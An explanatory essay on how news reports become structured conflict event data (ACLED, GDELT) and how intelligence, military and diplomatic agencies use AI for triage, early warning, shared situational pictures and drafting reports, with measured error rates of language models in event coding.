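# AI that summarises and maps reported events for government and security analysts, and the role of human judgement

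## Event data and how it reaches the analyst's screen

Governments, armed forces and international organisations follow wars, protests and diplomatic disputes partly through software. It turns news articles, broadcasts and other published reports into structured records of events, which it presents as counts, maps, alerts and written summaries. Political scientists began building such records by hand during the Cold War. Programs took over much of the work from the 1990s, and large language models (AI systems trained on text, which can classify, extract, translate and summarise) have recently taken over more of it. Analysts often see only a dot, a number or a paragraph, and to judge whether to believe it, they need to know which choices people or programs made in producing it.

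Event data is a collection of event records, each setting out who did what to whom, where and when, based on one or more reports. The records follow common rules so that people can count, compare and map them. A codebook sets out these rules, including the event types and how to classify a report. The data is human-coded if a person determines what goes into each record, and machine-coded if a program does. A record looks like a row in a spreadsheet. ACLED (Armed Conflict Location and Event Data, a non-profit that tracks political violence and protest worldwide) uses 31 columns, including the date, two main actors, the event type, coordinates, reported deaths, the sources and a short note in plain words.

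An event record keeps a few fields about one incident, while the news article behind it may describe three incidents and include quotations and doubts. GDELT Cloud, a platform that produces event data automatically, warns users that it "does not directly observe world events" and only structures what others have published. ACLED keeps forecasts separate from event data, in a tool called the Conflict Alert System. According to ACLED's *Conflict data* page, it predicts the number of violent events in every country over the next six four-week periods. Event data normally comes from open sources, so an outsider can often trace a record back to a published report, whereas classified reporting comes from informants, intercepted communications, satellites and embassies, and few people may see it. The parties to a war can try to influence published reports, and ACLED says death tolls are especially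 prone to manipulation by armed groups.

### One clash, from the radio to the map

In an invented example, a local radio station posts a short item in the local language on Wednesday 4 March 2026. The station reports that soldiers fought the Northern Front near the town of Dareva on Tuesday evening, while army artillery shelled rebel positions in the hills, and that several people died, including two herders caught in the crossfire.

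The item first has to be collected, and that depends on whether somebody put the station on a list. ACLED's researchers go through regularly reviewed lists of sources every week, on a platform meant to ensure that they check the same ones each time. They select and verify particular social media accounts rather than scraping in bulk. An automated system uses a crawler instead. GDELT, the largest such system, scans the world's news every 15 minutes, according to *World News Map*, a site that plots its data. In both cases a person chose the sources or wrote the rule for finding them, and if the station falls outside that choice, the clash may never enter the data.

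The next step is translation. ACLED relies on researchers who know the language. A machine pipeline translates the item or passes it to a model that can handle the original, so software determines whether an ambiguous verb means "fought", "attacked" or "confronted". Machine translation has become very cheap. *Great News From GDELT Project* (Price, 2026) relays GDELT's announcement that Google's Gemini model had translated more than 2.4 million non-English television broadcasts for about $54,000, a little over two cents each.

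A relevance filter then removes articles about football, weather and anniversaries of old battles. Older filters look for keywords, so they can let through a report on a "battle" for the league title. Language models can also use the surrounding text. In *The AI-GPR Index*, Iacoviello and Tong (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini instead of a keyword search to score about 5 million American newspaper articles for geopolitical risk, and found that this reduced false positives. Their index rates whole articles and does not record events, but the filtering problem is the same. A human coder applies the codebook's entry rules directly. For ACLED, a battle needs two organised armed groups and no minimum number of deaths, and a protest needs at least three people gathered in person.

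Precision and recall measure how well a filter or classifier works. Precision is the share of records labelled as a given type that really are that type, and recall is the share of all real cases of that type that the system finds. If a program labels 50 reports as armed clashes and 40 of them are, while the full set of reports contains 80 clashes, its precision is 80% and its recall is 50%. Loosening the filter usually raises recall but lowers precision, and whoever sets the threshold chooses the balance for every analyst who uses the results.

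The coder or program then has to extract the actor, action, target, place and date from the Dareva item. Here the actor is the army, the action is fighting, the target is the Northern Front, the place is near Dareva, and the date is Tuesday 3 March, not the Wednesday on which the item appeared. The passage also reports shelling, so it contains two actions. Ma, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *MDAF*, a language-model system for coding governments' foreign policy texts, point out that models handling several events at once can attach the actor from one event to another. Their workflow therefore separates the events, each with its own actor and target, before classifying them. In the Dareva item, the same error might produce a record of the Northern Front attacking the herders.

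The researcher must also enter a number for deaths, even if the report says only "several". ACLED's rules convert "several" to either 3 or 10, depending on the scale and context of the attack. "Dozens" becomes 12, "hundreds" becomes 100, and a report that doesn't mention deaths is entered as 0. A 3 in the fatalities column can therefore mean that a source counted three deaths or that a researcher converted a vague word by rule. In this example, the researcher enters 3.

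Classification assigns the event to a category in the codebook. ACLED has six event types and 25 sub-types, arranged in a hierarchy so that overlapping violence does not count twice. A battle ranks above shelling, so the Dareva fighting and the artillery fire become a single Battles event. Its sub-type is "Armed clash" because no territory changed hands. The herders' deaths are counted in the battle's total and mentioned in its note. The column for civilian targeting correctly stays blank under ACLED's definition, because the herders were not the target, so an analyst who filters for attacks on civilians will not see this event.

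GDELT uses a different codebook, CAMEO (Conflict and Mediation Event Observations), which has a top-level category for fighting. GDELT also scores each event from −10 (most hostile) to +10 (most cooperative), based only on the event type. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) notes that a military clash scores −10, and that a protest by 10 people gets the same score as one by 10,000.

By Wednesday afternoon an international agency has reported "fighting in Dareva district", and several newspapers have copied it. Deduplication means recognising that these reports describe the same event and keeping one record. A human coder compares the details and cites the most thorough, reliable and recent report. A program compares features such as wording, place and date, and treats two reports as the same event if their similarity passes a threshold. GDELT Cloud first groups articles into clusters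 and generates events from those. Its *Changelog* entry of 19 November 2026 describes a second automated review that now decides more of the cases where a new report is a likely but not certain repeat. ACLED's researchers, however, record violence by the day, so if the fighting continues into Wednesday they will enter a separate event, and five days of reported fighting will become five events.

Geocoding assigns map coordinates to the place name. A person or a program looks Dareva up in a list of places, picks the right one if there are two, and decides how to treat the word "near". ACLED uses the town's central point and marks the location as precision 2 on a scale from 1 (a named town) to 3 (a wider region, sometimes placed at the provincial capital if no better location is available). The coordinates have four decimal places, equivalent to about ten metres on the ground, but no source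 located the fighting that exactly, and ACLED says its coordinates mark nothing more specific than the named place. Automated geocoding can be much less precise. GDELT Cloud warns that most of its events are placed at the central point of a country or region.

The database then stores the record with an identifier, its sources and a timestamp. Provenance, the traceable path from a statement on the screen back to the original report, depends on which source details the database keeps. ACLED names its sources except where local ones have asked for anonymity, while GDELT Cloud's *Conflict Data* feature links each event to the articles behind it. Researchers can also revise a stored record. If a human rights group publishes seven victims' names in April, an ACLED researcher can change the death toll from 3 to 7 under the same identifier, and an analyst who downloaded the data in March will have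 a different figure from one who downloads it in May.

In aggregation, a program adds up records by time and area, using units that a person chose. ACLED's *FAQ* describes files by week and province, by month and country, and by year and country. In the weekly file, the Dareva clash adds one to its province's event count, the same as a battle with 300 dead would. The two events count differently if the analyst looks at fatalities instead.

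The analyst enters the process at the display stage, where the clash may appear as a dot near Dareva, a darker shade on a province, an alert that the week's count has crossed a threshold, or half a sentence in a summary. Designers chose the colours and the threshold. If a language model writes the summary, it also selects which events to mention, usually without a person deciding what each sentence includes.

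### From hand coding to language models

Researchers built the early collections by reading reports and coding events by hand. Two of these collections became models for later ones. Charles McClelland's World Event/Interaction Survey (WEIS) sorted diplomatic interactions into 22 categories ranging from cooperation to conflict, according to Ma and colleagues. Edward Azar's Conflict and Peace Data Bank instead placed events on a numerical scale from cooperation to conflict. Hand coding was slow and expensive, which limited how many events researchers could cover and how often they could update the data.

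In 1994 the political scientist Philip Schrodt created the Kansas Event Data System, a program that coded events automatically. Its successor, TABARI, followed in 2000. These programs match the words of a sentence against dictionaries of actors and verb phrases, and use the grammar to identify who acted on whom. They are fast and perfectly consistent, so they also repeat their mistakes, and they miss more events when a long sentence contains several. Work on CAMEO, the codebook that much of the field then used, also began at the University of Kansas in 2000, partly because the WEIS categories had proved awkward to automate. CAMEO was therefore partly shaped by what a program could apply.

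In 2008 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS), which combined a machine-coded event database with forecasting models. In the first phase, several teams competed to predict crises from historical data, and the winner, Lockheed Martin, combined six models. American military commands later tested the system. POLECAT, another machine-coded dataset, has since replaced the ICEWS event data and uses a revised codebook, PLOVER, instead of CAMEO.

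GDELT, the Global Database of Events, Language and Tone, took automation furthest. Kalev Leetaru created it with Schrodt and others, and its records go back to 1979. PeaceRep's *Global Realignments* (2022) defines a GDELT event as a date-stamped record of how a news story's content is classified under CAMEO. The record therefore describes what a story contained, and no person has confirmed that the reported event happened.

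Clionadh Raleigh started ACLED in 2005 as part of her doctoral work on African conflicts. It reached worldwide coverage in 2022, with people still in charge of the coding.

Classifiers trained on labelled examples came after the dictionaries and before today's language models. Zhukov (2023) built one for the war in Ukraine, a fully automatic system called VIINA that uses only local news sources and its own dictionary of places. VIINA captured about as many events as GDELT and ICEWS, but its events were spread across the map more like those in the human-coded ACLED. This suggests that some of the difference between human-coded and machine-coded data comes from the choice of sources and place lists, not from whether people or machines do the coding.

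With language models, developers no longer need to write dictionaries and can instead supply a codebook's definitions in ordinary prose. GDELT Cloud takes a similar approach, generating conflict events from article clusters using ACLED's published method and categories. It states that it is not affiliated with ACLED and that the two datasets are not comparable row for row. Developers still have to decide how much a model should do alone. In tests by Ma and colleagues, splitting the task into linked steps gave better classifications than asking for everything in a single prompt.

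### GDELT and ACLED today

GDELT Project's *Global Knowledge Graph (GKG) Reaches 1 Billion Articles* reports that one GDELT dataset, which indexes the people, places and themes in each article, has catalogued more than a billion news articles since 2015. The project has also moved beyond event records. Its blog describes experiments in 2026 in which Gemini monitored live events and wrote background reports on them, and Leetaru's *soft launch of two new daily trend analysis reports* (2026) announced machine-written analyses of a television channel's whole day of coverage.

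ACLED publishes far fewer events but checks them much more thoroughly. It reports an output of more than 375,000 events a year, from over 5,000 sources in more than 100 languages. Trumanitarian's *Data deification*, a podcast interview with Raleigh, puts ACLED's staff of data collectors and analysts at more than 250. ACLED (2023) describes a weekly cycle of checks in which researchers review their own entries, a regional manager compares them with those of other coders, and a final reviewer looks for consistency across regions. Programs check the formatting only after these reviews.

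| | GDELT | ACLED |
|---|---|---|
| Who codes | Programs | Researchers with local knowledge; a language model adds a few tags |
| Speed | Scans news every 15 minutes | Weekly, more often for some regions |
| Volume | Over a billion articles catalogued since 2015 | Over 375,000 events a year |
| Checking | Automatic, with no human approval of each record | Three rounds of human review, then automated format checks |

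The two volume figures are in different units, articles and events, so dividing one by the other would mean nothing.

ACLED advertises its data as work that "can't be replicated by AI", and has defended human coding by arguing that programs produce duplicates and false positives and can read little beyond English. The language argument is weaker now that translation is cheap. The argument about duplicates is stronger, since GDELT Cloud was still changing how it handled them in November 2026.

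ACLED uses language models in a narrow role. ACLED (2025) describes a model, trained on examples labelled by staff, that assigns four tags for attacks on energy, health, education and residential buildings in Ukraine. After six months of weekly checks, accuracy ranged from 95.6% to 98.7%, measured on events that either had received a tag or contained a relevant keyword. ACLED publishes the tags before anyone has reviewed them, and staff correct them over the following week. ACLED's *Election violence automated tags* extend the method worldwide, while researchers still assign the standard tags by hand. In both projects, a researcher has already decided that the event happened, who took part and where, and the model only adds a label based on the note in the event record.

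ACLED is stricter about other people's models, and its *Content Usage Terms*, dated July 2025, forbid using its data to train, test or improve any AI system that would create a substitute for ACLED. Its own practice is likely to keep changing, partly because of competition. In the talk *Assessing Challenges*, Hart (2025), ACLED's head of global data collection, named cost, slow delivery and AI-driven rivals among the pressures on the organisation. ACLED has responded by automating collection from selected sources, automating more of its tagging, and adjusting its review process to release data sooner.

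## How intelligence, military and diplomatic staff use these systems

Government analysts rarely work from event records alone. An intelligence officer may view satellite images, intercepted messages and embassy cables alongside a feed of coded news, and much of the software handles several of these at once. Officers use it to triage incoming material (sort it by urgency or relevance before anyone analyses it), warn of new crises, maintain a shared picture of current events, and draft documents. Most public information about these uses comes from officials' speeches and agencies' own websites, which cover a tool's purpose much more often than its performance.

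### Triage of incoming material

A triage system determines which items people see first and which they never see. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the US government, uses one called NGA Maven. According to the agency's web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, Maven's models detect and identify objects in images and video and direct analysts to abnormal or significant activity in near real time. The analyst then works out what the activity means. The agency is also building ASPEN, a system that learns the normal pattern at known sites and searches for unusual behaviour at places nobody was watching.

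A paper from the Aspen Institute (2024) says the CIA uses AI for tasks including content triage, translation and transcription, and gives a platform called OSIRIS as the clearest example. Aid organisations also have large amounts of information to sort, but smaller budgets. At the Data for Peace conference in June 2026, the Norwegian Refugee Council presented a system called CLEAR under the title "Lost in 90 Tabs". Uppsala University's *Agenda, Tuesday 16 June (Stockholm)* describes how CLEAR takes in conflict data, news, weather, displacement figures and field officers' notes, groups them into events and sends alerts to aid workers, who decide how to respond.

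In September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, set out plans to make more use of AI in analysing data. *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes its cybersecurity chief as expecting tasks that take days or weeks to go "much faster". A few days later, *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026) reported from anonymous sources that the agency was replacing its directorates with centres for China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence, to get intelligence to battlefields sooner. The agency's head, General Joshua Rudd, had started a 30-day countdown for the change, and a current and a former official said he and his deputy knew it would "break things".

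ExecutiveGov quotes that deputy, Tim Kosiba, as saying that what the models put out "will always require that human to double-, triple-check" that the agency is complying with the law. A legal check on output can't catch an intercept that a model ranked too low for anyone to open. If 10,000 of a month's intercepts matter and the system's recall is 95%, 500 of them stay unread, however carefully people check the rest.

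### Warning of new crises

The European Union publishes more about its conflict early warning system than most governments do about theirs. The European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, leads the system, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) supplies scientific models through its Disaster Risk Management Knowledge Centre. The main model, the Global Conflict Risk Index, covers 140 countries and forecasts four years ahead. According to the JRC's *The Global Conflict Risk Index and EU conflict Early Warning*, the model estimates the probability of violent conflict and its likely intensity, measured in battle-related deaths, and multiplies the two.

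Multiplying probability by intensity can give very different risks the same score. With invented numbers, a 5% chance of a war rated 8 for intensity scores 0.4, and so does a 40% chance of a small insurgency rated 1. A diplomat would prepare for these two risks differently, and so needs to see both parts of the score. The EU also draws on country specialists, who add their own knowledge and reporting to the score, and the EEAS and its partners use the results to decide which countries need a joint conflict analysis. According to the Civil Protection Knowledge Network, the JRC's online portal also offers short-term forecasts, charts of recent conflict events and maps of current crises, and combines them in a one-page profile of each country.

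Officials may make little use of such tools even where they exist. In March 2025 the JRC and the EEAS surveyed policymakers at a workshop they held in Brussels. *The Future of Conflict Early Warning* (Schvitz, Corbane and colleagues, 2025) reports that most respondents used quantitative data regularly but few used AI tools. Respondents blamed limited access, lack of training and doubts about data quality, and they wanted more automation in writing reports and briefings. People who attend a workshop on conflict data are probably keener on it than their colleagues, so use across the institutions may have been lower still. AI tools have also spread widely since then, and the survey can't show how much these officials use them now.

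The workshop's panellists added that a forecast alone doesn't give policymakers enough to act on. Policymakers also want to know who is fighting, where, how many people are affected and what kind of violence it is. An event record contains roughly these fields, which is one reason event data and forecasts tend to appear on the same dashboards. Some decision-makers still trusted human-collected intelligence more than any forecast.

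The JRC was also testing language models. Most conflict models deal with civil wars and rely on domestic conditions such as demographics and the economy, so they are of little use for disputes between states. The JRC's monthly "thermometer" instead measures tension between pairs of countries, on a scale from diplomatic accusations to military confrontation. As part of this work, a language model was used to re-sort ACLED's event records into categories suited to interstate disputes. Schvitz and colleagues call the early results promising. An ACLED researcher establishes what happened, the model classifies the type of interstate event, and an EU analyst sees the resulting level of tension.

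United Nations staff are building similar tools. Uppsala University's *Agenda, Monday 15 June (Stockholm)* describes two that the UN Development Programme (UNDP) launched at the Data for Peace conference. The Risk Anticipation Data Hub brings together tens of thousands of risk indicators and has a chatbot that answers questions about them. INFORM Warning, which UNDP works on with the JRC, turns forecasts for several kinds of hazard into an analysis of how risks may develop. For its launch, the organisers planned a simulation in which participants would look at the software's forecasts for the next 12 months and vote on where to spend a limited budget.

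UN practitioners at the conference emphasised most what the data can't contain. UNSSC, the UN's staff college, co-organised a panel there with staff from the UN's political and peacekeeping departments, its operations and crisis centre and UNDP. UNSSC argues in its account of the discussion that a conflict analyst may notice a new tension through local relationships before any historical dataset reflects it. It adds that a manipulated report can still be useful because it may reveal the intentions of the people behind it. A program that discards unreliable reports would lose that information. The panel's argument is plausible, but the account includes no example of an analyst noticing something that a system had missed.

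*Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) is the most detailed assessment of AI for this purpose. It is a joint report by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American non-profit that works on technology and national security, and Britain's Alan Turing Institute. The research team reviewed three years of literature and interviewed academics, companies, and British and American officials who produce or use conflict models. The team concluded in April 2025 that no AI system could reliably and consistently predict geopolitical flashpoints.

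Balakrishnan and colleagues found that the available models forecast over very different periods. Some give a country an instability score for years ahead. Others estimate the outcome of an expected event, such as an election, weeks or months in advance, and still others predict where events will happen over the next few days or weeks. The long-range scores attracted the sharpest criticism because they often repeat what specialists already know, such as that Niger is likely to be less stable than Denmark.

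The report identified two uses as the most promising. One is tracking indicators of conflict risk more accurately by using more data, and more kinds of data. The other is working out possible scenarios immediately after a shock, such as a coup, which could help most in regions that intelligence services usually neglect. Neither requires the system to predict the shock itself. Balakrishnan and colleagues compare this to tracking how much dry wood has piled up and which way a fire would spread, without knowing when somebody will strike the match. They want analysts to treat each model's output as one data point to compare with others, not as finished intelligence.

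Models have improved greatly since April 2025, so the conclusion about what AI can predict may be out of date. But the two obstacles behind that conclusion depend less on the quality of the model. The first is a lack of data, because wars and coups are rare and in some countries nobody collects the relevant information. The second is that many crises depend on one person's decision, which may be impulsive or secret. A better model can get more from the existing evidence, but it still has no record of a president's private conversation with two advisers.

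### A shared picture of the situation

A common picture is a live map or dashboard that many people consult at once, so that a headquarters and a field unit work from the same facts. The US military's main example is Maven Smart System. Both it and NGA Maven, the imagery tool, grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a Georgetown University study, describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The software gathers data from many sensors, highlights images for intelligence analysts to review, and shows friendly forces and targets on a map. It also adjusts what each user sees to their role and security clearance, which helped NATO members take part in a 2023 exercise. People choose or dismiss targets and approve each strike.

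The study also contains an often-repeated staffing comparison. Probasco reports that the corps, using Maven Smart System, matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell in Operation Iraqi Freedom, which many regard as the most efficient in US military history. The corps's cell had roughly 20 people, while the Iraq-era cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

The comparison measured the efficiency of a targeting process, which involves finding targets, getting approval and assigning them to units that can fire. Probasco doesn't define "performance" or give the underlying times or counts, and the evidence comes from exercises and from interviews whose subjects she doesn't name. The comparison is also between staff firing at practice targets and staff fighting a war. The two staff numbers may not count the same thing, since 20 is the size of a cell and 2,000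 seems to include everyone who supported one. Satellites, networks and ordinary software also improved in the roughly two decades between the two cases. The comparison is decent evidence that a small team can now run a process that used to need a very large one. It doesn't show how much of the reduction in staff came from AI, and it isn't evidence about whether a small team would understand a political crisis as well as a large one.

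CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the United States used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, ten times what was possible before. That count doesn't show how many of the targets the military had identified correctly. Al-Monitor (2026), citing media reports, says the places hit that day included a school in a building that had once been part of a military complex. It is unclear what part, if any, the software played in choosing it. The Pentagon and Palantir, a company behind the system, declined to comment to Al-Monitor on Maven's performance.

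Civilian organisations use shared pictures of events to cover the period before official figures arrive. When fighting closes borders, counts of displaced people can reach the UN's refugee agency, UNHCR, weeks late. Its eRADAR system estimates current movements in the meantime, a method known as nowcasting. It starts from confirmed conflict events, checks them against several remote sensing sources, and produces nightly estimates of movement across more than 100 border crossings in at least 17 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. UNHCR staff can then decide where to send help before the official count arrives. Errors in the event data carry over into the estimates, so the system can't estimate how many people fled a clash that was never recorded.

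The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies has built GINA, a system for diplomats that tracks diplomatic, military, economic and media interactions between states. Schvitz and colleagues describe a version under development in which a user types a question in ordinary language, a model turns it into a database search, and the system writes an answer from the results. Diplomats no longer need to know how the database works, but unless the screen also shows the search, they can't tell whether it matches their question.

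Governments buy much of this technology from companies. The Army Research Laboratory managed the main contracts for Maven Smart System, and a contractor, ECS Federal, brought in other companies and sometimes dropped them. Probasco counts at least 21 software and AI firms, including Microsoft, IBM and Amazon's cloud business, working in 90-day cycles of development and testing. A news report on NGA's website says the agency planned to spend more than $700 million on data labelling, which involves marking objects in images to train models to recognise them. The CIA used to take up to 24 months to acquire a new technology and at least nine more to assess its security. Its director, John Ratcliffe, counted nearly 400 acquisitions in six months under a new procedure, according to the CIA's *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026). Buying technology also gives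 the supplier some say in how an agency may use it. In 2026, Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk.

### Drafting written products

NGA was probably the first American intelligence agency to routinely produce and circulate finished products without human involvement and label them as such. In June 2025 its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, told a conference that the agency now put such products in a standard template marked "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports that people took no part in producing or sending them. Whitworth said military commanders, the defence secretary and the president were among those who needed to know this, so that they could ask further questions.

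The label includes a matrix showing which steps a machine carried out, so a reader can tell whether software interpreted the image or only distributed the result. Software also fills in the label. A spokesperson said the agency couldn't publish the template or its full wording, so outsiders can't judge how clear it is. Whitworth also said that in targeting, warning and the safety of navigation, a person may need to double-check the model. He didn't explain how the agency separates those cases from products made without human involvement. A picture of unusual activity at a missile site could easily be both routine output and a warning.

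The CIA followed on 9 April 2026, with far less detail, when its deputy director, Michael Ellis, told an SCSP event that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Accounts of the speech differ on how much of the report AI wrote. OODAloop repeats Politico's phrase "autonomous intelligence report", The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* says "fully autonomous", and Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) makes the strongest claim. But SCSP's own summary of the event, *AI+Intelligence Summit*, calls the report "AI-assisted", which would normally mean that a person wrote it with help.

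Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) gives a fuller account of the speech, but it doesn't identify the report's subject, the model, its source material, or who reviewed or received the text. Ellis disclosed that the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025. His announcement shows that the CIA was willing to let a machine produce a report and to say so publicly, but not that the report was good. Omissions and inventions in machine-written text are a problem even when the source material is public.

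Ellis also said the CIA plans to put AI "coworkers" into its analysis platforms, within two years according to Semafor. They are to draft key judgements, edit for clarity, compare drafts with the agency's standards for analysis, help with triage and point out trends for a person to examine. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. The agency says the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts".

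That is hard to reconcile with the first item on the list. Key judgements are the main conclusions of an intelligence assessment, and a busy reader may read nothing else. An analyst who receives a draft of them starts by considering the model's conclusion rather than having to form one. Having the model check a draft against written standards leaves much more of the thinking to the analyst. Ratcliffe also distinguished people from software in his June speech, saying that "only people can decide which path to follow". Whether a person's approval amounts to a decision depends on how much time, evidence and authority that person has.

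American intelligence officials also disagree about who should receive unreviewed output. Wayne McCool, a retired CIA executive who spoke at the same summit as Ellis, wanted analysts to experiment freely but not to expose policymakers to unrefined results. NGA sends some of its machine-made products straight to senior readers and relies on the label to identify them as machine-made. This is easier to defend when a product answers a narrow question, such as whether a ship is in port, because somebody can quickly check the image again, which isn't possible with a judgement about what a government intends.

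### The case for automation

Officials who favour these systems usually start with the volume of data. NGA expects that the geospatial data available could triple over five to ten years as new government and commercial satellites come into service. William Adkins, a senior official at the agency that runs America's spy satellites, said in September 2026 that "we don't have enough humans to go through all this". In GovCIO Media's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China*, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency says that machines should take over rote tasks so that analysts can concentrate on analysis. The volume argument is the strongest of the four that officials make, because without machines, realistically, nobody would read most of this material.

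One argument for these systems is speed, because an earlier warning leaves more time to act. Balakrishnan and colleagues grant that human analysis is easy to explain and makes clear who is responsible, but they describe it as slow and limited in how many sources it can cover. An analyst may also misjudge a source or not know that it exists. Officials often add that rivals won't wait. Vanderbilt University's *AI is a strategic necessity in modern intelligence work, national security* (2025) reports that Lakshmi Raman, the CIA's head of AI, called the technology "a strategic necessity" for this reason. Ratcliffe said that the agency would not "make perfect the enemy of good". But the time saved helps only if somebody uses it, and participants at the Brussels workshop complained that governments tend to react to crises rather than act early, even when they have been warned.

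No agency employs enough linguists to follow every local broadcaster, so cheap machine translation lets analysts follow more sources. Balakrishnan and colleagues count machine translation and automatic web collection among the main reasons models can cover more than an analyst could by hand.

Supporters hope these systems will help most in neglected regions. Intelligence services concentrate their staff on a few rivals, which for the United States are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A system that monitored everywhere else around the clock could alert managers to an anomaly in a country with no full-time analyst, and they could then move staff to it. Balakrishnan and colleagues argue that Britain has a particular interest in this because instability in middle-sized powers, especially in the Commonwealth, can affect it directly.

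Places with few analysts often have few reporters as well. The UN human rights office organised a session on this problem at the Data for Peace conference. The session description calls most forecasting and early warning systems "biased toward data‑rich contexts" and says they often detect a crisis only after escalation has begun. Automation can therefore help a great deal in covering a country whose newspapers and radio stations produce more than foreign governments have had time to read. But in a district with no reporters or telephone network, somebody has to collect the information first.

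## Errors in turning a news report into a record

Even when a reporter describes an event accurately, the record made from the report can be wrong, sometimes in just one field. The invented sentences below are again about the town of Dareva.

| Error | Sentence in the report | What the record wrongly shows |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong event type | "Soldiers arrested forty villagers in Dareva." | An attack on civilians (ACLED classes arrests as "strategic developments") |
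| Actor and target swapped | "Soldiers whom the Northern Front ambushed on Tuesday have returned to barracks." | Soldiers ambushed the Northern Front |
| Wrong date | "On Friday the governor visited people wounded in Tuesday's clash." | A clash on Friday |
| Wrong place | "Speaking in the capital, the minister confirmed the fighting near Dareva." | Fighting in the capital |
| Threatened event | "The Northern Front will shell Dareva unless the army leaves." | Shelling in Dareva |
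| Remembered event | "Dareva marked ten years since a bomb killed thirty people at its market." | A new bombing with thirty deaths |
| Invented detail | "Fighting has resumed outside Dareva." | Two deaths, which no source reported |
| Missed event | "Families near the Dareva bridge buried three sons after a night of gunfire." | Nothing, because the sentence names no attacker |

An analyst will usually spot the mistake by opening the original report, but if the system missed the event, there is no record to check. The table covers only mistakes in reading a single report. The Cline Center, a research institute at the University of Illinois, has identified 19 types of error that can affect event data, according to *Challenges and Applications of Automated Extraction of Socio-political Events from Text* (2022). Duplicates and uneven media attention can distort a count even when every record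 is correct.

### How often each mistake happens

*Using LLMs to create analytical datasets* (2025) reports how accurately a GPT model extracted events from Colombian news about the country's armed conflict. The researchers checked 514 randomly chosen articles by hand. The model got the location right in 98.6% of them. It named the wrong armed group, or missed one, in 3.5%, and it made 53 errors in the number of victims, a rate of 10.3%. If no article contained more than one of these errors, about one record in seven contained an error.

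Before the check, the researchers had removed the hardest articles, the 59,380 that discussed several distinct events. They assumed that each event would also have its own article. That is reasonable for a large bombing, but a killing in a remote village may appear only in a monthly round-up, in which case the filter causes it to be missed.

*Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of the small model GPT-4o-mini on reports for the Global Terrorism Database, a collection of more than 200,000 attacks since 1970. Here too, the model sometimes described the wrong event when the article was a round-up. The researchers also looked at reports that left out a detail, such as the number of wounded, where the right entry is "not available". Most of the models tested gave that answer in only about a quarter of these cases and filled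 in a value in the rest. When a model did answer "not available", the report contained the information about half the time. Invented values look the same in a spreadsheet as reported ones, so analysts can find them only by checking the source.

In the same study, experts could accept or reject the model's suggestions. They accepted the country it suggested 92% of the time, but the location only 40% of the time. Gu and colleagues attribute the low figure for location to a vague definition, because "location" could mean anything from a region to a particular building. The Colombian project got 98.6% for a field with the same name, so an error rate measured with one codebook and one set of articles may be a poor guide to the error rate with others.

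Telling plans from completed actions is difficult because reports use the same words for both. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an Algerian activist's hunger strike. Under PLOVER, the codebook that POLECAT uses, announcing the strike is a threat and carrying it out is a protest. Ending it after negotiations is "yielding", which counts as cooperation. A program that matched only the words "hunger strike" would record all three as protests.

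How developers prompt a model can greatly affect its accuracy. Ma and colleagues asked a model to sort passages from government texts into five stages, from a bare intention to a completed action. When one prompt covered every question, the model got the stage right in 61% of 356 passages. Asking about the stage separately raised this only to 65%. Accuracy rose to 93% when the model first reasoned in ordinary prose and a second request put its answer into the required format. News reports that mix several people's claims may be harder to sort than these official statements.

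### Battles recorded as attacks on civilians

Some classification errors matter much more than others. Fighting between armed groups can be lawful, but deliberately attacking civilians is a war crime, so a program that confuses the two can wrongly implicate an army in a war crime or hide one it committed.

*Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (Muki and Owolabi, 2026) tested six language models on the descriptive notes from 1,000 ACLED events in Nigeria and 1,000 in Cameroon, dated 2020 to 2024. The models had to assign each event one of ACLED's six event types, and the researchers treated ACLED's own label as correct. Four were general models that anyone can download. The other two, AfroConfliBERT and AfroConfliLLAMA, had extra training on 81,104 ACLED events from Africa.

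| Model | Accuracy, Cameroon | Accuracy, Nigeria | Battles labelled as violence against civilians, Cameroon | Same, Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.8% | 65.4% | 18.3% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68.8% | 78.5% | 10.3% | 6.1% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 66.2% | 76.0% | 4.1% | 1.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 69.9% | 79.3% | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| AfroConfliBERT | 94.3% | 97.2% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| AfroConfliLLAMA | 96.4% | 97.0% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

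The general models classified events correctly about 62 to 79% of the time, and the adapted ones 94 to 97%. Gemma, a small Google model, labelled 62 of 339 Cameroonian battles (18.29%) as violence against civilians, but it labelled none of the 362 attacks on civilians as battles. Because these errors all run in one direction, they don't cancel each other out in a total. They would raise the count of attacks on civilians from 362 to 424, or by 17%, even if the model classified everything else correctly.

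Adding worked examples to the prompt didn't reliably help. With three examples per category, Gemma mislabelled 6.5% of the Cameroonian battles, but with five it mislabelled 10.0%. OLMo mislabelled 4.1% with no examples and 11.2% with five.

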